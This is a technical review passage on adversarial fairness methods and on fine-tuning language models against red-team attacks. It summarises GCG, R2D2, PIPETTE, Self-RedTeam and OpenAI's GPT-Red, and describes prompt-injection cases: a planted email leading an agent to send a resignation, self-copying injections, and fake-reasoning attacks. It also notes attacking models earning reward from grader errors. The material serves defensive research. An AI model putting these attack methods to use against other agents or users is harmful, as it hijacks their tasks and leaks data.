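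It therefore requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict when the outcome is more common in one group. In the census data that Zhang and colleagues used to test their method, 30.0% of the men and 10.9% of the women earned more than $50,000 a year. A perfectly accurate predictor would satisfy equalized odds but miss demographic parity by 19 percentage points. Achieving parity would mean different error rates for men and women, unless the predictor could not tell high earners from low earners.

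The developer chooses between demographic parity and equalized odds by choosing the adversary's inputs. If the adversary receives only the prediction, any difference in prediction rates between the groups helps it predict group membership, so training pushes the predictor toward demographic parity. If it also receives the true outcome, the prediction helps only when it contains information about the group that the outcome doesn't, so training pushes the predictor toward equalized odds. In both cases the adversary receives the predictor's probability rather than its yes-or-no decision, because gradients cannot pass through a hard cutoff.

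### The predictor's update

The adversary lowers its own loss L_A by ordinary gradient descent. The predictor, with weights W and loss L_P, takes a step against

$$\nabla_W L_P \;-\; \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A} \nabla_W L_P \;-\; \alpha \nabla_W L_A$$

The first term improves the predictions. The middle term is the projection of the predictor's gradient onto the adversary's, and subtracting it removes any part of the predictor's step that would change the adversary's loss. The last term raises the adversary's loss, and α sets how strongly.

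Suppose the predictor has two weights, its gradient is (2, 2), the adversary's is (1, 0), and α is 0.5. Without the middle term, the expression equals (1.5, 2). A small step in the opposite direction lowers the adversary's loss, so the protected attribute becomes easier to guess despite the penalty. The projection of (2, 2) onto (1, 0) is (2, 0), and subtracting it leaves (−0.5, 2). A small step opposite to that raises the adversary's loss and still lowers the predictor's.

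Zhang and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial problem. A coin flip r determines a person's group, a hidden quantity v equals r plus noise, and u and w are two noisy measurements of v. The predictor takes r and u as inputs and predicts whether w is above zero. Ordinary logistic regression learned a score of about 0.7u + 0.7r. With an adversary enforcing demographic parity, the score became 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. Because u is on average one unit higher in the group with r = 1, the difference u − r has the same distribution in both groups, and so do the predictions. Deleting r from the inputs would not have equalized the predictions, since u is correlated with r. The predictor needs r to cancel the group's effect on u, so two people with the same u get different scores if they belong to different groups.

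They trained a logistic regression on the census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, once normally and once with an adversary enforcing equalized odds between the sexes. The last row below is calculated from the counts they published.

| | Women, ordinary | Women, debiased | Men, ordinary | Men, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
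| Predicted to earn over $50,000 | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining differences in error rates were not statistically significant. The 10-point gap in the last row does not violate equalized odds.

The error rates converged mainly because the predictor got worse where it had been doing well. It wrongly predicted that 313 low-earning women earned more than $50,000, up from 120, and missed 1,416 high-earning men, up from 1,194. It made fewer mistakes about low-earning men. But it identified 327 of the 590 high-earning women, two more than before, so it still overlooked them almost as often.

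Zhang and colleagues' first models got stuck in local minima and often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. To get this result, they had to increase α throughout training while reducing the predictor's step size. They describe the method as "often touchy", since the wrong settings make it diverge quickly.

### The guarantee and its conditions

An adversary that always predicts the base rates of the two groups has an expected cross-entropy loss equal to H(Z), the entropy of the protected attribute Z. If the prediction Ŷ carried any information about Z, the best possible adversary would have a lower loss, H(Z|Ŷ). So if the best possible adversary cannot get below H(Z), the prediction and the attribute are independent, which is demographic parity. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label Y, and the threshold becomes H(Z|Y).

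This argument depends on three conditions. The adversary has to be the best possible one, not just the one that training produced. The training set has to be large enough to represent the population. Both networks have to converge, which Zhang and colleagues assume but do not prove. A weaker adversary gives a weaker guarantee. If it can fit only straight lines, its failure shows at most that no linear relationship remains.

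The first condition is fairly easy to meet when the adversary receives only a single predicted probability, since a small network can learn nearly everything that one number reveals about a binary attribute. But a developer hardly needs an adversary in that case. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, point out that for yes-or-no decisions, training against an optimal adversary that receives only the outputs is equivalent to adding the gap between the groups to the loss as a penalty. An adversary is more useful, but much harder to trust, when its input is a representation of hundreds of numbers.

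### Cleaning a representation

Madras and colleagues imagine a data owner who sells processed data to companies without knowing how they plan to use it. Some buyers may care only about accurate predictions, and others may want to discriminate. The owner wants to supply data that neither kind of buyer can use to build an unfair classifier.

Their design follows the one that Edwards and Storkey introduced. An encoder f turns each record into a representation, a classifier g predicts the outcome from it, a decoder k reconstructs the original record, and an adversary h guesses the protected attribute:

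$$\min_{f,g,k}\ \max_{h}\ \ \alpha L_C(g) + \beta L_{Dec}(k) + \gamma L_{Adv}(h)$$

L_C and L_Dec are the errors of the classifier and the decoder, while L_Adv rises as the adversary's guesses improve. The weights α, β and γ set the balance between them. The decoder matters if the buyer's task is unknown, because without it the encoder tends to discard whatever the owner's task doesn't need.

In both of these designs, the adversary and the other networks take turns. Gradient reversal, familiar from domain-adversarial networks, trains them all in a single pass. The layer that flips the adversary's gradient on its way back to the encoder also multiplies it by a chosen strength λ, so the encoder's total gradient is

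$$\nabla L_{task} - \lambda \nabla L_{adv}$$

which is the update of Zhang and colleagues without the projection. An encoder trained this way can therefore still take steps that help the adversary, whenever the task's gradient pulls hard enough in that direction.

Madras and colleagues also proved that the best possible adversary's score is an upper limit on the gap between two groups' rates of yes predictions, for any yes-or-no classifier built on the representation. The score is the share of group 0 that the adversary identifies correctly, plus the share of group 1, minus 1. If a classifier outputs yes for 50% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, an adversary could copy its outputs, treating yes as group 0 and no as group 1. Its score would be 0.5 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.2, which equals the gap between the two rates. The best adversary scores at least as high as this copy, so the limit holds even for a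 classifier designed to discriminate.

They tested the idea on insurance claims and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with age over or under 70 as the protected attribute. They trained the encoder with an adversary for equalized odds, froze it, and used it to predict ten kinds of insurance claim not used in its training. They measured unfairness as the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates. It was about 20% lower on average than for predictors trained directly on the raw data, and their approach was the fairest of the five they compared on seven of the ten tasks. An adversary that received only the classifier's outputs during training did not produce comparable transfer, so the adversary should receive whatever the later user will receive.

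On one task, the encoder reduced the sum of the two gaps only from 0.510 to 0.439. A separate network trained on the finished representations could still predict the age group with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 74% from always guessing the larger group.

### What a new classifier can recover

The theorem assumes the best possible adversary, but training uses only one adversary, which may not be the best. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how much information such an adversary can miss. They trained an encoder to predict whether a tweet originally contained happy or sad emojis, and used gradient reversal to remove information about the tweeter's race. The race labels came from an earlier project that inferred them from location and wording, so they mostly reflect dialect. The data contained equal numbers from each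 group, so guessing a tweeter's race would be right half the time.

The adversary's accuracy soon dropped to around 50% and stayed there, and it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained an attacker, a new network with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. The attacker reached 56.0% accuracy, so the encoder had removed less of the attribute than the adversary's accuracy suggested.

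An accuracy of 56% may sound close enough to chance to ignore. But the attacker's guesses are themselves a decision rule. Let p be the share of group A that the attacker labels A, and q the share of group B that it labels A. With two groups of equal size,

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = 0.56 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p - q = 2 \times 0.56 - 1 = 0.12$$

A lender who approved everyone the attacker labelled A would approve the two groups at rates 12 percentage points apart. The lender would need only the supposedly cleaned representation and a network with one hidden layer.

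The 12-point gap is a lower limit on the worst gap a later user could produce, because a better attacker might find a larger one. The training adversary's 49.0% corresponds to a gap of only 2 points, but that is also a lower limit, so the adversary's failure doesn't set an upper limit on the worst gap. The emoji classifier's own decisions may differ between the groups by less than 12 points, since nobody trained it to separate them.

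The same formula gives larger gaps for the other pairs of tasks and attributes. In the "mention" task, the model predicts whether a tweet addresses another user.

| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary | Attacker's accuracy, after adversarial training | Gap from the attacker's rule after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 12 points |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 26 points |
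| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 17 points |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 15 points |

Adversarial training removed some of the information in every case, but very little for gender and age. On 166,000 tweets not used to train the encoder, the attacker's accuracy for race in the emoji task rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. A developer who checks for leakage only on the original data may therefore underestimate it.

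Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the encoder had completely removed the protected attribute from its representations of the training tweets and failed only on new ones. They found that it had not, since attackers tested on held-out parts of the training data were right between 58.1% and 64.3% of the time. The tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words, and the encoder may have had too few examples of those words to learn to remove the information they carry. The adversary's task was also harder than the attacker's, because the encoder changed with every batch during the adversary's training but was fixed during the attacker's.

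Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. In the emoji task, widening the adversary from 300 hidden units to as many as 8,000 never improved on the original result. Raising λ to 5 reduced the emoji classifier to chance. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but two did worse than one, and with ten the main task failed to train. When Elazar and Goldberg made race correlate with the emoji label, as it might in real data, some of the wider adversaries left far more information about race than the standard one did, with attackers reaching 69.4% accuracy instead of 60.6%.

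Results on images are more encouraging. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) used an adversary to remove information about gender from a network that recognizes objects in photographs, then trained separate attackers to predict gender from its outputs. The attackers' accuracy fell from 70.5% to 64.9%, while the network's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, fell only from 53.8 to 52.5. Blacking out every person in the photographs reduced the attackers' accuracy about as much, to 64.0%, but cut the F1 score to 41.8.

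Some of the remaining leakage came from the task itself. If women appear more often in photographs with plates, correctly reporting a plate gives a clue to gender. Wang and colleagues estimated that an attacker could predict gender with about 60.4% accuracy from a network with the same F1 score that made only random mistakes, so the excess leakage had fallen from about 10 points to 4.6. They varied the attackers' size and training data and found that most estimates stayed within two points of each other, but they still describe measured leakage as a lower bound on the true amount.

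### Erasing linear information

An attacker limited to linear rules is easier to rule out, because each of its scores depends on a single direction in the representation. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, applies this to a model that has already been trained. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction the classifier used from the representation, and repeats until a new linear classifier does no better than chance. RLACE turns linear erasure back into an adversarial game, which *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes as being between a linear predictor and a linear transformation of limited rank.

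*LEACE* (2023) replaces the search with a formula. It proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if, and only if, all groups have the same average representation. The "if" part holds because, under a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear predictor's average loss over a group is at least its loss at the group's average representation. When all groups share that average, giving everyone the predictor's answer for that average does at least as well as using the predictor.

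The formula equalizes the averages with the smallest possible change, measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the part correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, the formula removes at most one direction. It needs no adversary or learning rate, and it always gives the same answer on the same data.

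LEACE's guarantee does not extend to approval rates, because even a linear rule can approve groups with equal average scores at different rates. Suppose a representation is a single number, with the values −1, −1 and 2 for three people in group A and −2, 1 and 1 for three people in group B. Both groups average zero, so LEACE would change nothing, and logistic regression trained to predict the group would give all six people the same score. Yet a rule that approves everyone above zero approves one person in group A and two in group B, a gap of 33 percentage points. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns convex losses, because the number of wrong answers is not a convex loss.

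Tests of finished classifiers support the same conclusion. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned two language models, BERT and DeBERTa, to predict happy or sad emojis, and compared several ways of reducing differences by race. They had planned to include adversarial training but dropped it after finding it "highly unstable and impractical" in early experiments. The gap in the table is the difference between the groups in the share of each class that the model identifies correctly, combined over the two classes. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs with different random seeds.

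| Method | BERT accuracy | BERT gap | DeBERTa accuracy | DeBERTa gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.9 ± 0.6% | 26.7 ± 1.9 points | 77.5 ± 0.5% | 27.0 ± 3.1 points |
| INLP | 75.6 ± 2.3% | 19.6 ± 4.5 points | 63.3 ± 16.1% | 8.6 ± 11.8 points |
| RLACE | 73.5 ± 0.3% | 14.2 ± 1.3 points | 74.8 ± 1.7% | 16.8 ± 5.9 points |
| Reweighting | 76.2 ± 0.6% | 12.4 ± 0.4 points | 76.6 ± 1.7% | 17.7 ± 1.0 points |

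INLP's small average gap on DeBERTa is misleading. The 16-point spread in its accuracy would be expected if some runs had collapsed to about chance, and a classifier that no longer works gives similar results for every group. A single run could have made INLP look excellent or useless. Reweighting, Orgad and Belinkov's own method, gives less weight to training examples from which an auxiliary classifier can easily predict race. It uses no gradient reversal, and its results varied much less than INLP's.

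On a second task, predicting people's occupations from short biographies, INLP and RLACE each reduced BERT's gap between men and women only from 13.6 to 13.1 points. Removing the linear trace of gender from a representation therefore doesn't necessarily close the gap in the decisions.

### New data and nonlinear attackers

LEACE calculates its averages from a particular dataset, and its guarantee holds exactly only on that dataset. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on face photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image encoders. The paper measures attackers by AUROC, the probability that an attacker scores a random person with the attribute higher than a random person without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 every time, as the theorem requires. On new faces, linear attackers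 averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder, and small nonlinear networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

LEACE ensures by construction that a linear classifier trained on the fitting data performs at chance, so that result is no evidence of privacy.

He and colleagues also proved that the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds reappears in representations. They illustrate it with chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The hospital might share representations of the images so that others can train models to detect a collapsed lung, but want to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The attacker could be another hospital that knows which of its own patients had tubes and wants to find out about the rest.

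A collapsed lung appears in about 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. Suppose a diagnostic score averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for the others, and carries no further information about tubes. It will then average 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for patients without. LEACE makes these two averages equal. A linear score can have equal averages only if it loses its diagnostic value or differs between patients with the same diagnosis depending on whether they had a tube, which leaks the attribute again. No representation can avoid both outcomes while the diagnosis and the attribute are associated.

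In the experiment, LEACE reduced a linear model's AUROC for detecting collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and it made collapsed lungs already treated with a tube harder to detect than untreated ones. After erasure, an attacker who knew each patient's diagnosis could still detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870.

He and colleagues then changed the formula to equalize the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung, which is the linear counterpart of equalized odds. This raised the diagnostic AUROC back to 0.865 and left the attacker's AUROC almost unchanged at 0.767. The modified formula needs enough examples of every combination of tube and diagnosis, and only about 100 of the images used to fit it showed a tube without a collapsed lung. It also no longer hides what the diagnosis itself reveals. On the face data, where most pairs of attributes are only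 weakly associated, its average advantage over LEACE was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

An older technique made the leak worse. It uses regression to estimate how the attribute shifts each representation, then subtracts that shift. Most of the difference between patients with and without tubes comes from their diagnoses, so the subtraction moves patients with tubes by an amount that mainly reflects collapsed lungs. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this movement distinguishes those who had a tube from those who didn't. Nonlinear attackers given the diagnosis scored 0.066 to 0.142 higher on these representations than on the original ones.

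## Fine-tuning a language model on attacks found by red teams

Attacks on a language model consist of text, and no limit like ε restricts what an attacker can write. To make a model withstand such attacks, developers collect successful ones and fine-tune the model to respond to them properly. The examples come from a red team, people or models assigned to find inputs that make a system fail.

How a model should respond to an attack depends on who is attacking. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get something the developer trained the model to refuse, so the model can refuse. In a prompt injection, the user wants something legitimate, such as a summary of unread emails, but one of the emails contains an attacker's instructions. An agent (a model that acts through tools such as email and web browsers) could stop this attack by abandoning the task, but then the user would get no summary. It has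 to ignore the attacker's instructions and still use the rest of the email.

### The procedure

1. Define a failure, with a rule that can sort responses into failures and acceptable answers.
2. Collect attacks from people, from an attacking model, or from both.
3. Verify that each attack really caused the failure and stayed within the threat model.
4. Fine-tune the model, either by showing it the desired response or by rewarding it when it produces one.
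5. Mix ordinary tasks into the training, so that the model stays useful.
6. Attack the new model and repeat.

The rule in step 1 affects every later measurement. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) compiled 510 harmful behaviours for comparing attacks and defences. They count a response as a failure if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if it did it badly, because otherwise an incompetent model would look safe. Some earlier studies had searched responses for particular phrases, and with that method the length of the responses alone could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. Many earlier classifiers also misjudged simple cases, such as a response that opens with a refusal and then complies.

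People wrote the attacks in early collections, including the 38,961 that *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) made public. Models can write attacks faster and in far greater numbers. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed that earlier automated methods usually produced either varied attacks or effective ones, but rarely both. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes how the company combines manual and automated red teaming to test and train models.

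Verification matters more when a model writes the attacks, because a model rewarded for causing failures will also find cases that are wrongly counted as failures. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the defending model was told to avoid Unicode symbols and pictograms. The attacking model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic checker recorded a failure. Training on that example could teach a model to avoid Chinese. OpenAI also rejects attacks that change more of the agent's surroundings than a real attacker could, and jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation.

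The developer may have to return to step 1 when a new kind of attack appears. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on September 25, 2026, that its attacking model GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves. An agent that reads one repeats it in the emails or files it writes, where other agents may read it. OpenAI had seen this only in simulations. According to *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese trade-press report, OpenAI has made self-copying one of GPT-Red's training goals. OpenAI predicts that future models will resist such injections because they will have encountered them before.

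### Fixed attack sets and R2D2

A developer who stops after step 5 has trained the model on a fixed set of attacks. OpenAI warns that a model can quickly overfit to the patterns in a limited set and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Adaptive tests have since broken several defences of this kind.

Mazeika and colleagues built an early alternative with the attacker in the loop, called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. Its adversary was GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to decide which parts of a prompt to change. GCG searches for a prompt x after which the model is likely to produce a chosen harmful string t. R2D2 trains the model on two losses:

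$$L_{away} = -\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t \mid x)\big), \qquad L_{toward} = -\log f_\theta(t_{refusal} \mid x)$$

Here f is the probability that the model assigns to a string given x. If training reduces the harmful string's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the first loss falls from 2.3 to 0.11. The second loss falls as a standard refusal becomes more likely. A third term, the ordinary loss on a set of chat conversations, helps preserve the model's other abilities.

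GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model of this size, so generating new attacks from scratch for every update would have been impractical. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks. At each of 500 updates, it draws eight of them, improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model, and trains the model on the results. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The run took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. Generating eight new attacks for each update, 4,000 in total, would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours at 20 minutes per attack.

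GCG succeeded on 5.9% of test cases against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two versions of Llama 2, the next most robust models to GCG. However, GCG was also the attack used in training. Averaged over all the attacks tested, both Llama models were more robust than the R2D2 model. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that robustness to many attacks may require training on several different kinds.

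They also reported that the model kept its general performance. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation, compared with 6.5 for a conventionally trained model from the same base. MT-Bench does not test for over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning needs an example of the right response to every attack. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) produce these examples automatically for prompt injections. They run the agent on the task without the injection, record its actions, and train it to take the same actions when the injection is present. The agent sees only correct actions in training, so it gets no feedback on what to do after a wrong one.

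In reinforcement learning, the agent acts for itself and receives a reward afterwards. He, Wang and colleagues use

$$r = U(1 - H)$$

where U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and H is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. Refusing to continue earns nothing.

The training compares several attempts at the same task. If two out of six attempts earn the reward, the mean is 1/3 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each success scores about +1.4 and each failure about −0.7. The update makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all six attempts succeed or all six fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. An attack is therefore useful for training only while the model resists it in some attempts but not all.

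This reward gives the same score, 0, to an agent that obeys the attacker and to one that ignores the attacker but abandons the user's task, even though the two failures need different corrections.

### Self-play and the missing guarantee

The attacking model can learn from the same kind of reward. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. It rewrites a harmful request to look acceptable and then responds to the rewritten request, and a separate model judges the outcome. In each role it can reason privately before it writes, but it doesn't see its reasoning from the other role.

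Liu and colleagues proved that if this kind of game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. The proof assumes that the judge gives a refusal a score of zero, a harmful response a negative score and a safe, helpful response a positive one. The defender maximizes the score and the attacker minimizes it. The defender could always refuse and score zero, so its score at equilibrium must be at least zero. The attacker already uses the prompts that give the lowest score, so no prompt can score below zero, as a harmful response would.

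The proof assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect one may be hard to achieve. "Safely" means only that the judge approves. Their training game also includes extra rewards that the theorem leaves out.

Some of those rewards address over-refusal. The attacker also receives harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a program that reads public government files rather than one that deletes them. The attacker has to make these requests look suspicious while keeping them harmless. The defender gains a reward for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses the same amount for doing the opposite. If half the requests are harmless, a defender that refuses everything gains nothing on average from this part of the reward.

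Liu and colleagues report that an attacker trained through self-play produced attacks that were 21.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The defender trained through self-play did 65.5% better on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, than one trained against a fixed attacker. Private reasoning increased the variety of attacks and reduced over-refusal.

These results support continuing to attack the model as it is fine-tuned, but red-team fine-tuning has no worst-case guarantee. No known method covers every prompt or document that a language model might read, whereas certified guarantees cover small changes to an image. Redwood Research ran into this limit when it trained a classifier to detect descriptions of injury. A red team may also never find the hidden trigger of a backdoor.

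### From the Atlas browser to GPT-Red

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes running the cycle on a product, the agent in the company's Atlas browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model that could send draft attacks to a simulator. The simulator ran the browser agent on each draft and returned the agent's full reasoning and actions. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, so its attacking model had an advantage over real attackers.

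In one attack it found, a user asked the agent only for an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the user's inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent, giving priority to the attacks that still worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users in December 2025. OpenAI gave no figures for the improvement. It said prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and advised users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need.

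GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the idea on a much larger scale. OpenAI trained it with about as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main GPT-5 models. In each round, OpenAI picks a task, a defending model, a place where an injection could appear and a goal, such as leaking private data. GPT-Red drafts an injection, then tries it on the defender and revises it as many times as its limits allow. Only the final version counts, and if it passes the validity checks, the defender encounters it in the middle of the task. Both models then learn from the result.

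Smaller experiments support parts of this design. Defenders trained against an attacker that kept learning became more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against a frozen one. An attacker trained against a frozen defender did well against that defender but worse against others. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. In a test with nine of them, attacks that beat one did not always beat the others, so the attacker had learned to look for what worked on each.

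Early in training, GPT-Red's attacks were direct commands to disregard the defender's instructions. Later, GPT-Red generated text resembling the defender's reasoning, which the defender treated as its own. An early version of these fake-reasoning attacks succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from the finished GPT-Red. The company measured how often each attack in a collection worked against a defending model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and saved the stronger half for testing. This suggests that at least some of the training attacks came from a stored collection. If so, that part of the training resembled training on a fixed attack set, though a large and varied one.

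### What OpenAI's figures measure

Some of the published results describe how well GPT-Red attacks, and others describe how well GPT-5.6 resists.

| Result | Who attacked | Model attacked | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 84% of scenarios, against 13% for people | GPT-Red and human testers | GPT-5.1 | The strength of GPT-Red |
| 0.05% of direct injections succeeded | GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 Sol | Resistance to the training adversary in held-out environments |
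| Under 4% of attempts succeeded | GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 | Resistance to the training adversary in the scenarios of the first row |
| The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% | Saved attacks from GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 | Resistance to stronger attacks and new kinds of task from the training adversary |
| The model resisted every attack, after correction of one grading error | People, in a 2025 contest | GPT-5.6 | Resistance to new attackers who could not adapt to GPT-5.6 |

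The comparison of 84% with 13% is therefore not evidence about GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's ability to test drafts explains part of its lead. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did much better once it could query the target model. OpenAI also cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

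The 0.05% figure is for a direct injection, in which the attacker writes in the conversation itself rather than in a document or web page. It counts individual attempts, and an attacker may make many. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 would be

$$1 - 0.9995^{1000} \approx 39\%$$

Real attempts are not independent, because a model may resist every attempt in one scenario and fail repeatedly in another, and an attacker can learn from failures. To find out how often a determined attacker would succeed, a developer should count the scenarios in which at least one attempt works.

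Only the human attacks in the last row came from attackers other than GPT-Red. People wrote them against earlier models, so none of these tests pits GPT-5.6 against a new attacker who could study its responses and try again. However, the GPT-Red exercise in the third row left out the other safeguards around OpenAI's products, which may make attacks look more successful than they would be in use.

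All of these figures are OpenAI's own. He, Wang and colleagues tested another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download. OpenAI trained it to prioritize a user's instructions over text from tools, but they still hijacked it on 37 of 40 tasks, using an adaptive search of up to 248 attempts per task. This model predates GPT-Red, so the result doesn't contradict the figures for GPT-5.6, but it shows how often such a search can succeed against a model with earlier safety training.

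### When more attacks give a weaker defence

He, Wang and colleagues asked whether a tool that finds more attacks also produces a better defence. They used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which each train an attacking model by reinforcement learning. The researchers ran both tools against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 tasks and kept every injection that worked. They then fine-tuned the models on each tool's successful injections, once with supervised examples and once with reinforcement learning.

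They tested the models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent work such as banking and travel booking. They used three attacks that were not used in training. One is a fixed set of injections that imitate the formatting of a chat. The other two are searches that rewrite an injection up to about 250 times in response to what the agent does. The worst-case rate below is the highest of the three success rates, with the number of hijacked tasks in brackets. The last row for each model comes from the researchers' own tool, PIPETTE-Red.

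| Model | Source of attacks | Attacks collected | Training tasks broken | Worst case after reinforcement learning | Worst case after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 33.4% | 27.5% (11) | 15.0% (6) |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 7,132 | 68.8% | 47.5% (19) | 12.5% (5) |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE-Red | 8,299 | 70.5% | 20.0% (8) | 2.5% (1) |
| Llama-8B | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 25.2% | 25.0% (10) | 15.0% (6) |
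| Llama-8B | PISmith | 1,783 | 27.3% | 27.5% (11) | 20.0% (8) |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE-Red | 2,112 | 41.1% | 10.0% (4) | 5.0% (2) |

On Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, PISmith's 7,132 attacks gave a worst-case rate of 47.5%, while RL-Hammer's 4,282 gave 27.5%. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the difference is between 19 and 11 tasks in a small test. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −1 to 41 percentage points, which just includes zero. A paired analysis might be more precise, because both models faced the same 40 tasks, but it would need the result for each task. The interval doesn't account for how much the result might vary between training runs.

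PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but two of those differences were only one task and two tasks, and the fourth setting favoured PISmith by one task. This pattern could easily be chance, since four tosses of a fair coin give at least three heads about 31% of the time. The data better support the more modest conclusion that, on Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke twice as many training tasks and collected two-thirds more attacks, with no consistent gain in robustness.

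The rates also don't measure how often agents fail in general. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded against an undefended Qwen3-4B on them.

### Many wordings, few strategies

He, Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because both tools kept rediscovering the same attacks. Once an attacking model finds a strategy that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it can earn reward by repeating that strategy on task after task. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these apply to wording rather than strategy. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their attacking model could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. PISmith rewards unpredictable word choice, but reduces that reward once its attacks start to succeed.

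To test the explanation, the researchers needed to count strategies rather than wordings. They had a language model describe how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They used dictionary learning, a method that finds a small set of building blocks and represents each description as a combination of a few of them. Using a dictionary of 32 building blocks, another language model rated how fully the known strategies explained a new injection, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

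If a tool keeps finding new strategies, its dictionary should explain unfamiliar attacks better and better. But RL-Hammer's score on unseen attacks levelled off near 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama-8B, and PISmith's stalled or drifted downward after the first two of nine measurements. These results fit the explanation that a lack of variety weakened the defence, but they do not prove it. Nobody has checked the rating model against human judgement, and He, Wang and colleagues do not claim that a lack of variety is the only cause.

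Their remedy is to pay the attacking model for new strategies. Alongside the reward for success, PIPETTE-Red gives a bonus of

$$r_{new} = H(1 - E)$$

where H is again 1 if the attack works and E is the score for how well known strategies explain it. A working attack with a score of 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.1, and one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns no bonus, so nonsense doesn't pay. The tool rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old strategies in it, so the attacking model gains little by returning to an earlier trick.

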